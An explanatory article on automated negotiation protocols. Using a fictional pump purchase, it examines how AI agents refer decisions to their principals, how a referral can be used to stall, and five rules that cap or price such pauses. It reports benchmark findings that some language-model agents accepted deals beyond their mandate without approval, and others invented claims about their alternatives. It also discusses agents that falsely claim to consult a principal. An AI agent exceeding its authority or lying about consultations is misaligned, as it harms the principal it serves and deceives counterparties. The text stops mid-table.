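# Negotiation protocol rules that cap referrals or charge for delay

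## Referrals, stalling and the five rules

In automated negotiation, software agents bargain by exchanging offers on behalf of people or organisations. A negotiation protocol sets out who may speak when, what counts as an offer, and how the talks end. The agents rarely have the authority to settle everything themselves. When one reaches a point that it may not or cannot decide, it can pause and say that it is consulting the person it works for. Such consultations are often real and useful, but an agent can also claim one in order to stall.

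A protocol can limit or discourage such pauses with five rules: it can cap their number, fix the length of each, let offers lose value as time passes, freeze existing offers, or penalise an agent that comes back with tougher demands. No published experiment appears to have tested any of the five directly on AI agents. The evidence comes from bargaining theory, studies of people, and work on agents in related settings.

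### A purchase of pumps

Suppose a manufacturer wants a batch of industrial pumps, and its agent bargains with a supplier's agent over price, delivery date and warranty. This fictional case follows the outline of a procurement example in *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025), which proposes a design for a language-model agent that negotiates for a business. The manufacturer is its agent's principal, the organisation the agent negotiates for. The supplier and its agent are the counterparty. From the supplier's side, these labels are reversed.

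The buyer's agent may agree to a price of up to $60,000, delivery within 30 days and the supplier's standard twelve-month warranty. Those terms are its mandate, meaning what it may accept without asking. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026), a theoretical paper on AI agents, defines a mandate more broadly, as a revocable record of what the agent may do, created by the principal's act of authorisation. So a mandate can change during the talks.

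The reservation value, by contrast, is the worst deal that a side still prefers to no deal. If another maker would sell equivalent pumps for $64,000 on the same delivery and warranty terms, the manufacturer should be willing to pay this supplier up to $64,000. The principal would therefore accept a price between $60,000 and $64,000, but the agent isn't authorized to. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) builds the same kind of band into a test of 17 language models that negotiate for a simulated person. Each model receives two thresholds. It may accept an offer above the higher one without asking, must never accept an offer below the lower one, and must ask about anything in between.

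At ten on Monday morning, the buyer's last offer is $58,000, with delivery in 30 days and the standard warranty. The supplier's agent replies with $62,000, delivery in 21 days and a 24-month warranty. The buyer's agent says it must ask its principal and sends nothing more until four in the afternoon. This pause is a referral. During it, the supplier's proposal is a standing offer, which the buyer can still accept.

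### Honest reasons to ask

The plainest reason is that the terms fall outside the mandate. Zhao and Li's agent has authority to discuss prices between $50,000 and $60,000 and must refer a request for $62,000. It may not commit to custom warranty clauses at any price. The software checks every draft message against these boundaries before sending it, and where a draft crosses one, it logs the event, notifies the principal and pauses the talks. (GAIA is a design proposal, with a plan for testing it but no test.) *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook on building agents, offers a more general rule. The agent should refer if

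$$p_{\text{success}} < \tau \quad \text{or the action is irreversible} \quad \text{or} \quad \text{cost} > B,$$

where $p_{\text{success}}$ is the estimated chance of success, $\tau$ a confidence threshold and $B$ the sum that the agent may spend alone. Read literally, the middle condition would send almost every binding purchase to a human, so an agent that follows this rule honestly will make at least one referral in any negotiation that nears a deal.

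Unclear preferences are a second reason for an agent to refer an offer to its principal. The supplier offers to deliver nine days sooner and to double the warranty, but the manufacturer may never have told its agent what either is worth. Even when a principal has given instructions, *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* points out that the agent can misunderstand what the principal meant. For human agents, the law partly addresses this through the doctrine of implied authority. As *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains, the doctrine lets an agent do what it reasonably understands the task to need, even without an explicit instruction. The agent also becomes liable for what it does beyond that authority. Because the limits of its authority are unclear, a cautious agent has reason to ask well before it reaches them.

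New facts can also require a decision from the principal. The supplier might disclose that it is about to discontinue the pump, or the manufacturer might cut its budget on Monday at noon. The IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026), a draft standard for agent authorisation, starts from the observation that agents need such decisions mid-task, long after the user started them. In Liu's benchmark, the simulated principal tightens its limit at the third turn in 30% of situations. Of the agreements that the models reached after such a change, 13% met the old limit but not the new one.

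Liu's results also show that agents can consult too little. In 2% to 23% of episodes, depending on the model, the agent made an agreement or shared a document without the required approval. Asking the principal a question used one of the ten turns in each episode. Liu did not vary this, so it is unclear whether losing a turn kept the models from asking. But any rule that limits or penalizes referrals will apply to agents that already skip some required ones.

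### What a stalling agent gains

Stalling means using a referral to gain from the delay rather than from the principal's answer. While the supplier's $62,000 offer stays open, the buyer's agent can ask other suppliers for a better price. A supplier that needs the order before its quarter closes may concede more as that date approaches. The agent can return with a tougher demand and say it came from a principal the supplier never meets. It can also take longer to study the offer without admitting that it wants more time.

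Human negotiators know these moves well. Harvard's Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Authority Do They Have?* describes a negotiator who reveals at the end of talks that she needs approval from "upstairs" and then comes back for more concessions. An unsigned advice page by Negotiation Dynamics lists limited authority as a way to get a delay without asking for one, and adds that some negotiators go back to their superiors when they know they could close the deal. Both accounts are practitioners' lore, and neither shows how common the practice is.

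There is even less evidence about AI agents. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), a study of bargaining by language models, found that some of them (OpenAI's o4-mini most of all) invented claims about their best alternative to a deal. A false claim of consultation would similarly be a lie the other side cannot check, but the study did not look for it. Slow bargaining is also weak evidence of deliberate stalling. In the supply-chain bargaining of *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), agents took more rounds than the game-theoretic solution calls for. Their reasoning traces suggest this was because they recognised the structure of the problem but then fell back on rules of thumb.

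### What a protocol can and cannot observe

A protocol can record messages, their arrival times, and the offers on the table before and after a pause. In Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for communication between agents, for example, every message carries an identifier and its sender's role, and a client can search for tasks by when their status last changed, according to Google Cloud's reference page *Package lf.a2a.v1*. Since version 1.0 (March 2026), A2A has also had a formal state for an agent that stops mid-task to seek authorisation. A sample record in AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) consists of the state, a timestamp and one line of free text giving the reason.

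A2A does not define what the resulting decision covers, what form it takes, how long it is valid or how anyone revokes it. The request also goes up the chain of delegation, from the agent towards the person who gave it the task. Because A2A shows tasks only to callers with access to them, a supplier's agent would not ordinarily see that the buyer's agent had entered this state. A negotiation protocol would need its own referral message, addressed to the counterparty, and the counterparty would have to take its content on trust.

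So the supplier's side knows that the buyer's agent announced a referral at ten and came back at four, but not whether the agent asked the manufacturer anything or what the manufacturer said. Even a truthful "yes, I asked" would not show that the referral was needed, because an agent can ask a question whose answer it already has. An agent can also ask the wrong question. With one model, agents in 27% of Liu's episodes sought approval for an amount that the counterparty had not offered. With every other model, the figure was at most 7%.

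The protocol might require proof of a referral. AGNTCY outlines a signed authorisation that would name the approver, the agents in the chain, the task and the permitted action, but notes that its own identity service does not currently issue one. A supplier could use it to verify that someone at the manufacturer had approved a deal. A refusal, however, would produce no authorisation to show. The authorisation also would not reveal that an agent had received approval at 10:05 and withheld it until 16:00, unless the record included a trustworthy time of decision.

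Sharing a full transcript of the consultation would settle more questions but carry a much greater risk, since an agent and its principal very often use a referral to discuss how far the principal will go. In Liu's test, a rule-based agent that normally captured 0.70 of the available surplus captured none once it added a sentence stating its reservation value. That loss is a worst case, because the scripted counterparty exploits a disclosed limit more aggressively than current language models tend to. It is still a good reason for the manufacturer to keep its consultations private.

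The usual advice to people is to ask about the other side's mandate at the outset, and Harvard's Program on Negotiation recommends this as a defence against a late claim that someone "upstairs" must approve the deal. Between agents, asking has the same difficulty, because the buyer's agent can understate its authority without fear of discovery, and an honest answer reveals its limit. In Liu's benchmark, the counterparty also exploited the auto-accept threshold whenever an agent revealed it.

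Designers can regulate a pause even if they cannot observe the motive for it. The same rule has to bind both sides, because neither principal controls the other's agent. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, call this arrangement federated governance, in which several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and each gives up sole control of the whole.

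### Two meanings of "escalation"

Writers on AI agents use "escalation" to mean passing a decision to a human. GAIA has a state named ESCALATE for this. The Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), a standard for purchases through software agents, has a checkout status named "requires_escalation", and UCP's *Checkout Capability* explains that the shopper then follows a link to the merchant and takes over. The merchant's system sets that status, so the seller knows why the purchase stopped, whereas in a negotiation the side that wants the pause declares it.

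In talk about conflict and bargaining, escalation means raising one's demands. A buyer's agent that offers $58,000 before a pause and $56,000 after it has escalated. Here "referral" always means a pause to consult a principal, and "post-referral escalation" means returning from that pause with a demand worse for the counterparty than the earlier position. GAIA's label STALL marks any timeout, such as three days without a reply, whatever the reason for the silence.

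### The five rules

| Rule | What it limits or prices | Who pays | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referral budget | The number of referrals that a side may make in one negotiation | The side that refers, which uses up its allowance | No further referral: the agent accepts within its mandate, makes a counter-offer or leaves |
| Consultation window | The length of one referral | The referring side, if the default on expiry goes against it; the counterparty waits until then | The protocol applies the default on expiry |
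| Offers that lose value with time | Every unit of delay, through a discount factor | Both sides if the whole deal shrinks; one side if the protocol charges only the agent that refers | No fixed limit: the value falls until no deal is better than walking away |
| Freeze | Changes to standing offers, and their withdrawal, during a referral | Chiefly the waiting side, whose offer stays open | The freeze ends with the referral, and both sides may move again |
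| Penalty for post-referral escalation | A return with a demand worse for the counterparty than the earlier position | The side that makes the tougher demand | The protocol compares the offers before and after, and charges that side or rejects the demand |

Suppose the pump negotiation allows each side a single referral. The buyer's agent uses its referral on the $62,000 offer. On Tuesday the supplier's agent proposes delivery in ten days at $61,000, with the standard warranty. The buyer's agent cannot ask again and may not accept a price above $60,000, so it must reject or counter an offer that the manufacturer might gladly have accepted.

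A four-hour consultation window would have closed at two o'clock on Monday, two hours before the answer came. What happened next would depend on the protocol's default, which might be to let the $62,000 offer lapse or to treat the silence as a refusal. Retail software already uses similar deadlines. Under UCP's *Schema Reference*, a checkout session expires after six hours unless the merchant sets another time, and an expired session counts as cancelled. However, that limit covers the whole session and does not restart for each pause.

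When a deal loses value over time, no single moment is decisive. A discount factor is the fraction of the deal's value that remains after one unit of time. At 0.99 per hour, the six hours of Monday's referral would leave $0.99^6$, or about 94%, of what the deal was worth at ten o'clock, whether or not the agent spent them consulting.

The freeze would hold the buyer to its $58,000 and the supplier to its $62,000 until four, even if another customer offered the supplier more for the same pumps at noon. The penalty could apply only once the buyer's agent returned. A new offer of $61,000 on otherwise unchanged terms would incur no charge, but the offer of $56,000 would.

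All five rules use only information the protocol can observe. The budget depends on the number of referral messages, the window and the discount factor depend on their times, and the freeze and the penalty depend on the offers. But four of the five apply only once an agent has announced a referral. A buyer's agent that leaves the $62,000 offer unanswered until four o'clock without announcing a referral uses up no budget and opens no window. Only a discount factor that runs on all elapsed time would penalize it for waiting, unless the protocol also sets a time limit for ordinary turns.

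## Alternating-offers protocols and the authority they assume

Much of the research on automated negotiation uses an alternating-offers protocol. One side makes an offer, and the other can accept it, make a counter-offer or leave. After a counter-offer, the first side has the same three choices. The talks continue until one side accepts or leaves, or a deadline passes.

ANAC's *Automated Negotiation League (ANL) 2026* (2026) sets out the current rules of an annual contest between negotiating programs. Under these rules, a counter-offer rejects and overrides the previous offer. If the buyer's agent in the pump negotiation answered $62,000 with $59,000, it could no longer accept the $62,000 unless the supplier proposed it again. The protocol also doesn't require the sides to move closer together. The buyer may lower its offer from $58,000 to $56,000, which the stricter monotonic concession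 protocol would forbid.

### Rubinstein's split

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out how two fully rational sides would bargain under this protocol if both lost something by delay. Suppose price is the only open issue, the manufacturer would pay up to $64,000, and the supplier would take as little as $54,000. A deal then creates a surplus of $10,000, which the price divides between them. The manufacturer's discount factor per round is $d_1$ and the supplier's is $d_2$, both between 0 and 1. There is no limit on the number of rounds, and both sides know all of these figures.

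Treat the surplus as 1. Let $x$ be the share that the buyer keeps when it proposes, and $y$ the share that the supplier keeps when it proposes. With no final round, the buyer faces the same situation every time its turn comes, so $x$ need not change from round to round, and nor need $y$. A supplier that rejects an offer can expect $y$ one round later, which is worth $d_2 y$ to it now. It will accept that much, and the buyer has no reason to offer more. The same holds with the roles reversed:

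$$1 - x = d_2\,y, \qquad 1 - y = d_1\,x.$$

Putting the second equation into the first gives $x = 1 - d_2(1 - d_1 x)$, and so

$$x = \frac{1 - d_2}{1 - d_1 d_2}.$$

This shows only that the split is an equilibrium. To see that it is the only one, let $M$ be the most the buyer could get as proposer in any equilibrium without empty threats. When the supplier proposes, it never has to leave the buyer more than $d_1 M$, so it can get at least $1 - d_1 M$. The buyer must therefore offer the supplier at least $d_2(1 - d_1 M)$, so $M \le 1 - d_2(1 - d_1 M)$. Solving for $M$ gives the formula above as an upper limit. Applying the same steps to the least the buyer could get gives the same number as a lower limit.

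With the buyer proposing first, the formula gives these prices for the pumps:

| Buyer's discount factor | Supplier's discount factor | Buyer's share of the surplus | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.80 | 71.4% | $56,857 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 52.6% | $58,737 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 50.3% | $58,975 |
| 0.80 | 0.90 | 35.7% | $60,429 |

The more patient side does better. Going first also helps, but the advantage almost disappears when a round of delay costs little.

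In every row the supplier accepts the first offer. At a price of $56,857 it gains $2,857. If it refused, it could propose next and keep $3,571, but a round later that would be worth only 0.8 × $3,571, the same $2,857. Each side already knows the other's position, so neither can learn anything by waiting, and waiting shrinks what they have to divide. Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, note that theorists have since looked for models in which rational bargainers do delay, and that the no-delay result has been surprisingly hard to overturn. Most models that produce delay leave one side uncertain about the other.

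In the last row of the table, the buyer's agent may not agree to more than $60,000, so it cannot make the $60,429 offer that the model prescribes. The outcome depends on whether anyone can raise the limit. If both sides know that $60,000 is final, the most the supplier can gain is $6,000. Waiting a round for that is worth 0.9 × $6,000, or $5,400, so the buyer can offer $59,400 and the supplier will accept. A limit that nobody can raise would therefore save the manufacturer about $1,000. But if a phone call to the manufacturer could raise it, the supplier has a reason to refuse $59,400 and wait for the call. Rubinstein's model does not address whether a limit can be raised, because its players have no principals.

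### Rounds, seconds and the current competition

*The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020) uses the term "proposal-based negotiation" for talks in which an agent can only accept, counter or terminate. Reyhan Aydoğan and colleagues devised the stacked alternating offers protocol for three or more parties. The agents act in a fixed order, and each can accept the most recent offer, replace it with a new one or walk away. They reach a deal only if everyone accepts the same offer. With two parties, the protocol is the same as ordinary alternating offers.

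Rubinstein's players can bargain forever, but software needs a deadline, which designers set in rounds or seconds. They often rescale time so that $t$ runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline. Vente and colleagues give the usual formula for a deal that loses value over time, $u \cdot \delta^t$, where $u$ is the deal's undiscounted value to the agent. With $\delta = 0.8$, a deal is worth 89% of its original value at the halfway point and 80% at the deadline. With $\delta = 1$, the deal keeps its full value, so the deadline is the only time pressure.

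Whether a limit is set in rounds or seconds makes a large difference to an agent that needs to consult, because a pause uses up no rounds but does use up time for both sides.

In the 2026 league of the Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC), two agents bargain over several issues, and both know in advance how many rounds they have. Each agent knows its own reservation value and its own utility function, which assigns a number to every possible deal, but it doesn't know the other agent's. ANAC has run every year since 2010. Its organizers expect to run the same leagues in 2027 but have not yet published the call for participation.

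The theme for 2026 was deception. Agent A's score for an outcome $o$ is

$$\frac{u_A(o) - r_A}{\max u_A - r_A} + \frac{\tau_A}{\tau_A + \tau_B},$$

where $u_A$ is its utility function and $r_A$ its reservation value. The first term is the agent's gain from the deal as a fraction of the largest possible gain. For the second, each agent has to estimate the other's utility function. The number $\tau_A$, between 0 and 1, measures how closely A's estimate ranks the outcomes in B's true order, and $\tau_B$ does the same for B's estimate of A. Suppose A's best deal is worth 1 to it, its reservation value is 0.4, and it settles for a deal worth 0.8. That earns 0.67. If $\tau_A$ is 0.8 and $\tau_B$ is 0.4, A earns another 0.67, so misleading the opponent can pay as well as bargaining well.

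Even in a league about deception, though, an agent can mislead its opponent only through its offers. It can't claim to be waiting for its principal, because the protocol has no message for that. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions*, the competition's league for agents that bargain with people adds text to the alternating-offers protocol, and agents may use other communication to influence the human negotiator. An agent in that league could type that it had to check with its boss, but the message would still not be a move in the protocol.

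### Why concessions come late

Many negotiating programs decide how much to concede by looking at the clock. Peyman Faratin, Carles Sierra and Nicholas Jennings published the standard formula in 1998. For a buyer, in the notation of *LLM Rationalis?*, it is

$$p(t) = p_{\min} + (p_{\max} - p_{\min})\,t^{1/e},$$

where $p_{\min}$ is the opening offer, $p_{\max}$ the highest price the agent will offer, and $e$ a number that sets the shape of the curve. Suppose the buyer's agent opens at $55,000 and may go up to $60,000. With $e = 0.2$ the exponent is 5, so at the halfway point the agent has conceded only $156 of its $5,000. After 90% of the time it has conceded $2,952, and it gives up the remaining $2,048 in the last tenth. Researchers call such an agent "Boulware", after a General Electric executive known for making one offer and sticking to it. With $e = 5$ the agent is a "conceder" and gives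 up 63% of its range in the first tenth of the time. (*LLM Rationalis?* attaches the two labels the other way round, which does not fit the formula it prints.)

When a deal keeps its full value until the deadline, the only risk in holding out is running out of time, and the other side may give way first. Suppose the supplier's agent starts at $65,000 and will go down to $54,000. If both agents concede late, with $e = 0.2$, their offers meet at $58,125, when 91% of the time has passed. If the supplier's agent concedes early instead, with $e = 5$, they meet at about $55,250, when 55% of the time has passed. Conceding early costs the supplier almost $2,900. A designer who expects to face late-conceding (Boulware) agents will therefore build another one, and most concessions will come close to the deadline. A known final round strengthens this effect, since whoever makes the last offer can ask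 for nearly everything that is left.

An opponent like this is easy to exploit by stalling. Suppose the limit is in seconds and both agents use $e = 0.2$. After 80% of the time, the supplier's agent offers $61,396. The buyer's agent waits until 95% of the time has passed, then sends a low counter-offer. The supplier's agent applies its formula and offers $56,488. It has dropped its price by about $4,900, mostly because the buyer's agent delayed, and the buyer gets a price $1,637 lower than if its agent had kept bargaining. The formula gives the same result whether the buyer's agent was stalling or had a real question for its principal. Vente and colleagues note that an agent that can estimate its opponent's deadline can tell whether stalling is likely to work.

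Strategies of this kind depend on a deadline. Buron, Guessoum and Ductor (2019), in *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent (Extended Abstract)*, built an agent for negotiations without one and could find only three existing agents to test it against. One of them, Nice Tit-for-Tat, bases its offers on the opponent's concessions, and its negotiations with the new agent never ended. The paper's business case is a company that sells its unpaid invoices at a discount to get cash immediately. The company may drop out at once if a customer pays early, so the time pressure doesn't rise smoothly towards a date that both sides know.

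Language models may not base their concessions on time either. In an experiment that allowed only numerical offers, *LLM Rationalis?* measured how concentrated each side's concessions were, from 0 (steady) to 1 (a single burst). Human buyers scored 0.60, and GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.04 as a buyer. The measure doesn't show whether a burst came late, and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so this is only a hint that the 1998 formula describes programmed agents better than it describes language models.

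### An agent that never has to ask

The competition gives each agent a utility function and a reservation value before the negotiation starts. The deal is final as soon as one agent accepts, and no principal has to ratify it. So the protocol assumes that the agent knows what every deal is worth and has the authority to agree to any of them.

Vente and colleagues, drawing on earlier work by Iyad Rahwan and colleagues, list the first assumption among the weaknesses of proposal-based negotiation, where preferences are usually fixed and completely known in advance. They also cite difficulty getting preferences from users as one of three main obstacles to wider adoption.

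The pump negotiation shows how much depends on it. A common form of utility function scores each issue separately and adds up the scores with weights:

$$u(\omega) = \sum_i w_i\, e_i(\omega_i),$$

where $\omega$ is a proposed deal, $e_i$ the score for issue $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. Let the price score run from 0 at $64,000 to 1 at $54,000, the delivery score from 0 at 30 days to 1 at 20 days, and the warranty score from 0 at twelve months to 1 at 24. The supplier's offer of $62,000, with delivery in 21 days and a 24-month warranty, scores 0.2, 0.9 and 1. Compare it with a deal the agent may accept on its own, at $60,000 on the standard terms, which scores 0.4, 0 and 0.

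With weights of 0.6 for price, 0.25 for delivery and 0.15 for warranty, the supplier's offer is worth 0.495 and the authorised deal 0.24. With weights of 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05, the offer is worth 0.275 and the authorised deal 0.36. Unlike a competition agent, an agent whose principal never stated the weights cannot tell which is better.

The second assumption gets less attention, perhaps because it does no harm in a simulation. If an agent may accept anything better than no deal, its mandate stops exactly at its reservation value. For the manufacturer's agent, there is a gap between the two, from $60,000 to $64,000. There is no such gap even in the competition's supply-chain league, where the agent does have a principal of sorts. According to ANAC's *Call for Submissions* for that league, the agent negotiates on behalf of a simulated factory manager whose goal is to maximise profit, often in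 several negotiations at once. The value of a trade is hard to work out because it depends on the other negotiations, but the agent has to calculate it with nobody to consult.

### Asking without a referral move

Under this protocol, the buyer's agent from the pump negotiation would have three options if it received the $62,000 offer and had a question for the manufacturer. It could leave, which would end the talks. It could break its mandate by accepting, as some of the models in Liu's benchmark did. Or it could make a counter-offer, which would keep the talks going but reject the $62,000. If the manufacturer then approved that price, the agent would depend on the supplier making the same offer again.

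An agent that needs to consult its principal can stay silent while it waits for an answer. If the limit is in seconds, this uses up the supplier's time too, and a time-dependent opponent will concede to the honest agent just as it would to one that was stalling. If the limit is in rounds, no rounds pass during the silence, and the supplier's agent can't tell whether the other agent is consulting or has crashed.

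Or the agent can send a filler offer, for example by repeating its $58,000. This uses up a round and, like any counter-offer, overrides the $62,000. It also misleads the other side. A Tit-for-Tat agent responds to its opponent's concessions, so it is likely to meet a repeated offer with no concession of its own. Agents that try to learn the other side's preferences can also draw the wrong conclusion. Buron and colleagues describe a standard method, Bayesian learning, that assumes the opponent concedes at a roughly constant rate. To an agent using this method, a buyer that repeats $58,000 three times while it waits for an answer appears to care a great deal about that price.

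Argumentation-based negotiation protocols also let agents give reasons for a bid or a rejection, so an agent could explain that it was waiting for instructions. Vente and colleagues point out that the receiving agent has to interpret the statement and decide whether to believe it, which is harder than calculating the value of an offer. A dedicated referral move would be simpler to process.

### eBay's Best Offer

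The largest body of evidence on alternating offers outside the laboratory comes from human bargaining on eBay, where sellers can list an item at a fixed price and invite offers through a feature called Best Offer. In *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020) studied more than 25 million listings on which buyers made an offer. The detailed figures below come from the 2018 working-paper version.

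At the time, each side could make up to three offers, not counting the list price, and each offer expired after 48 hours. The seller could accept, decline or counter. If the seller declined, the buyer could make another offer, and the buyer could pay the list price at any point. The sample covers single items listed on the US site between May 2012 and June 2013, at prices up to $1,000. Of 88.4 million listings, about a fifth received an offer. Those listings produced 25.4 million bargaining threads (one buyer and one seller haggling over one item), involving 4.7 million buyers and 1.2 million sellers.

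The first offer averaged 61% of the list price. Sellers accepted 33% of first offers, countered 27% and declined 40%. After a decline, 37% of buyers made another offer. Overall, 45% of threads ended in a deal. Rubinstein's model predicts immediate agreement, which occurred only in the third of threads where the seller accepted the first offer. This is unsurprising, since neither side knew what the item was worth to the other.

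Patience seems to help buyers, as the theory predicts. Backus and colleagues counted buyers as patient if they later chose the slowest shipping. These buyers paid 5.7 to 7.2 percentage points less for used goods, relative to the item's usual price, but there was no significant difference for new goods. Shipping choice is a rough proxy for patience, since a buyer on a tight budget might both haggle harder and refuse to pay for express delivery.

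On average, each side moved by about the same amount with every offer, and the concessions did not speed up towards the end as they do on a Boulware curve. However, each new offer on eBay starts another 48-hour clock, so the parties have no shared deadline to wait for. The closest thing to one is the cap on offers, but only about 1.1% of threads reached it, and most of those failed. eBay raised the cap to five in 2017 to help such negotiators reach a deal, but the data end too early to show whether it did.

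Most people who made a counter-offer did so long before the 48 hours were up. Using the same data, Fong and Waisman found that buyers took 6.1 hours on average and sellers 5.4. They also estimated how one side's delay affects the other. Slow bargainers may differ from fast ones in many ways, so Fong and Waisman predicted each person's delay from their behaviour in an earlier negotiation with a different opponent over a different item. They reasoned that someone who is rarely online in a given week will be slow in both negotiations, for reasons unrelated to the second item.

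Doubling a seller's delay made buyers 6.3% less likely to counter and lowered the chance of a sale by 4.4%. It raised the final price, relative to the buyer's first offer, by only 74 cents. Doubling a buyer's delay made sellers 5% more likely to accept, but also 3% more likely to decline, and it had no clear effect on the chance of a sale or on the price. Stalling therefore gained either side little, if anything. Fong and Waisman could not establish whether anyone delayed on purpose. The data include whether the two sides exchanged messages but not what they wrote, so it is unknown how many of these pauses were consultations.

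Best Offer also has a simple form of mandate. A seller can set an auto-accept price, which buyers cannot see, and an auto-decline price. eBay accepts offers above the first and declines offers below the second without asking the seller, who decides on everything in between. Liu's benchmark gives language models the same three zones. On eBay, a buyer whose offer falls in the middle zone may wait up to two days for an answer.

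## When a cost on referral separates consultation from stalling

Sellers on eBay gained almost nothing by replying slowly, but bargaining theory describes situations in which waiting brings much larger gains. An agent in such a situation could use a referral as an excuse to wait. Whether a charge on referrals would deter this without also deterring honest agents depends on how much the stalling agent gains by waiting and how much honest agents gain by consulting.

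### Outlasting a private deadline

An agent can profit by waiting if the other side has to settle first. In 1999 Tuomas Sandholm and Nir Vulkan modelled two agents that divide a surplus of known size, each with a firm deadline that only it knows. Both can make offers at any moment, and they have a deal as soon as their offers are compatible. In the only equilibrium, each agent demands the whole surplus until its own deadline and then concedes everything, according to the summary in *Optimal deadlines for agreements* (Damiano, Li and Suen, 2011).

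In the pump negotiation, with its $10,000 surplus, the price would be $54,000 if the supplier had to close by Friday and the manufacturer could wait until Tuesday, and $64,000 if the deadlines were reversed. Neither agent can avoid this result by proposing a compromise early. An agent with plenty of time has no reason to offer one, so the offer suggests an early deadline, and the recipient does better to hold out for the rest of the surplus. In most cases the discount factors don't affect the outcome.

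Agents outside the model can often settle somewhere in between, which makes waiting a gamble. Suppose the buyer's agent could close now at $59,000 and thinks there is a 70% chance that the supplier's deadline comes first. If it waits, it will pay $5,000 less if that happens and $5,000 more otherwise, for an average saving of $2,000. At even odds, the average saving would be zero. A referral lets the agent take this gamble without repeating an extreme demand. It may also stop the clock if the protocol limits the time for ordinary turns.

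### Waiting as a signal

An agent may also wait to show that delay does it little harm. Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let bargainers choose how long to wait before making an offer, and found equilibria in which they signal their strength by delaying. According to Cramton's *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, the model assumes that everyone knows what the item is worth to the seller, but the seller doesn't know which of two kinds of buyer it faces, one of which values the item much more than the other.

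Suppose the supplier will take $54,000, and the manufacturer would pay either $64,000 or only $56,000. If the supplier knew which, and offers could follow each other quickly, Rubinstein's formula would split the surplus about evenly, at $59,000 or $55,000. The keen manufacturer would therefore like to pass for the other one. It gains $5,000 if it pays $59,000 now. If it waits and then pays $55,000, it gains $9,000 multiplied by $D$, the fraction of value that survives the delay. The pretence doesn't pay once

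$$9{,}000\,D < 5{,}000, \qquad \text{or} \qquad D < 0.556.$$

With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, that takes about 58.5 hours. A buyer that stays silent from 10:00 on Monday morning until 8:30 on Wednesday evening has shown that the pumps are not worth much to it. The less keen manufacturer would never pay $59,000, but it can wait that long and still come away with a gain worth about $556.

Admati and Perry found that this delay does not disappear as the minimum time between offers becomes very short. Cramton extends the analysis to the case where neither side knows the other's value. Both sides wait at first, and each grows more pessimistic as the silence continues, because an opponent with more to gain would already have made an offer. When one side makes an offer, the other accepts at once or waits before making a counter-offer. If offers can follow each other almost instantly, a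 buyer that counters waits until the fraction of value left equals its own surplus divided by the surplus of a buyer on the borderline of accepting. A buyer with half the borderline surplus therefore waits until half the value is gone, which takes 69 hours if the value shrinks by 1% per hour. Cramton's equilibrium is one of a continuum, so rational bargainers might behave this way but don't have to.

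A supplier could also sort buyers itself by asking $59,000 on Monday and announcing that the price will fall to $55,000 late on Wednesday evening. Economists call this screening. The side that lacks information sets the terms and learns from the other side's choice. It works only if the keen manufacturer believes that the supplier won't lower the price sooner.

Charging for time shortens this wait but doesn't remove the reason for it. If the discount factor fell to 0.98 per hour, the less keen buyer would need to wait only 29 hours, but it would still have to give up 44% of the deal's value to be believed. Replacing the delay with a flat fee would not work. The keen buyer saves $4,000 by pretending to be less keen, while the less keen buyer gains only $1,000 from the deal, so any fee high enough to stop the pretence would also drive away the less keen buyer.

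The signal also depends on the other side keeping its offer unchanged and staying in the talks. In Cramton's model, a bargainer that has made an offer cannot revise it until the other replies, much as under a freeze. Wickelgren's *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining* lets the seller end the talks and sell on the spot market. This can limit how far a low-valuation buyer can signal by delay. The seller can be worse off with this option, because high-valuation buyers become less willing to accept its offer immediately.

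### Limited authority

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that an agent can gain from having limited authority. He imagines a house worth $20,000 to its buyer, whose agent has permission from a board of directors to pay at most $16,000. The directors cannot meet again for several months. If the seller knows all this, he must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But if the seller has already committed himself to $19,000, neither side can change its price, and the house goes unsold even though both wanted a deal.

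Schelling reasons from examples and offers no formal model. In his examples, the agent's instructions are very hard to change and the other side can see this. A messenger has the same advantage if his principal has sent him too far away for new instructions to reach him before the talks end. A buyer might try to bind himself by betting a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000, but Schelling points out that the seller could find the third party and pay for the buyer's release.

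By this logic, a referral weakens the buyer's agent because it shows the supplier that the $60,000 limit might move. To recover its leverage, the agent has to come back with a refusal, for example that the manufacturer has considered $62,000 and won't pay it. If the supplier then drops to $60,000, the agent has saved $2,000, perhaps without having asked anyone. The supplier can't check whether the manufacturer really refused, but ignoring the refusal is risky because some refusals are real.

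A protocol that restricts referrals can strengthen Schelling's tactic. If both sides know that an agent cannot consult the principal again, even a low mandate binds the agent nearly as firmly as if the board could not meet, so the principal has a reason to set it low. The manufacturer might then authorise $57,000 instead of $60,000.

Hubbard (2018), in *Stalling, Conflict, and Settlement*, shows that stalling may be a defendant's best strategy in a legal dispute even when neither side has private information. The plaintiff's only alternative to settling is to sue, which is expensive, so the defendant can put off settling until the plaintiff has paid to file. A supplier facing a claim for faulty pumps could use referrals to its head office to delay a settlement in the same way.

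### A test for any cost

Let $c$ be the cost of a referral to the agent that makes it, in whatever form the protocol charges it. Let $g$ be what the agent would gain from a stall, and $v$ the value of an honest referral, both before the charge. An agent that weighs only these amounts stalls if $g > c$ and consults if $v > c$. A cost separates the two cleanly only if

$$g < c < v \quad \text{for every honest referral}.$$

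Such a cost exists only if the least valuable honest referral is worth more than the most profitable stall.

Suppose an honest referral is worth either 20 or 80, with equal chance, and a referral made to stall is worth 40. The table shows which of these referrals an agent would still make.

| Cost of a referral | Honest referral worth 20 | Stall worth 40 | Honest referral worth 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
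| Below 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
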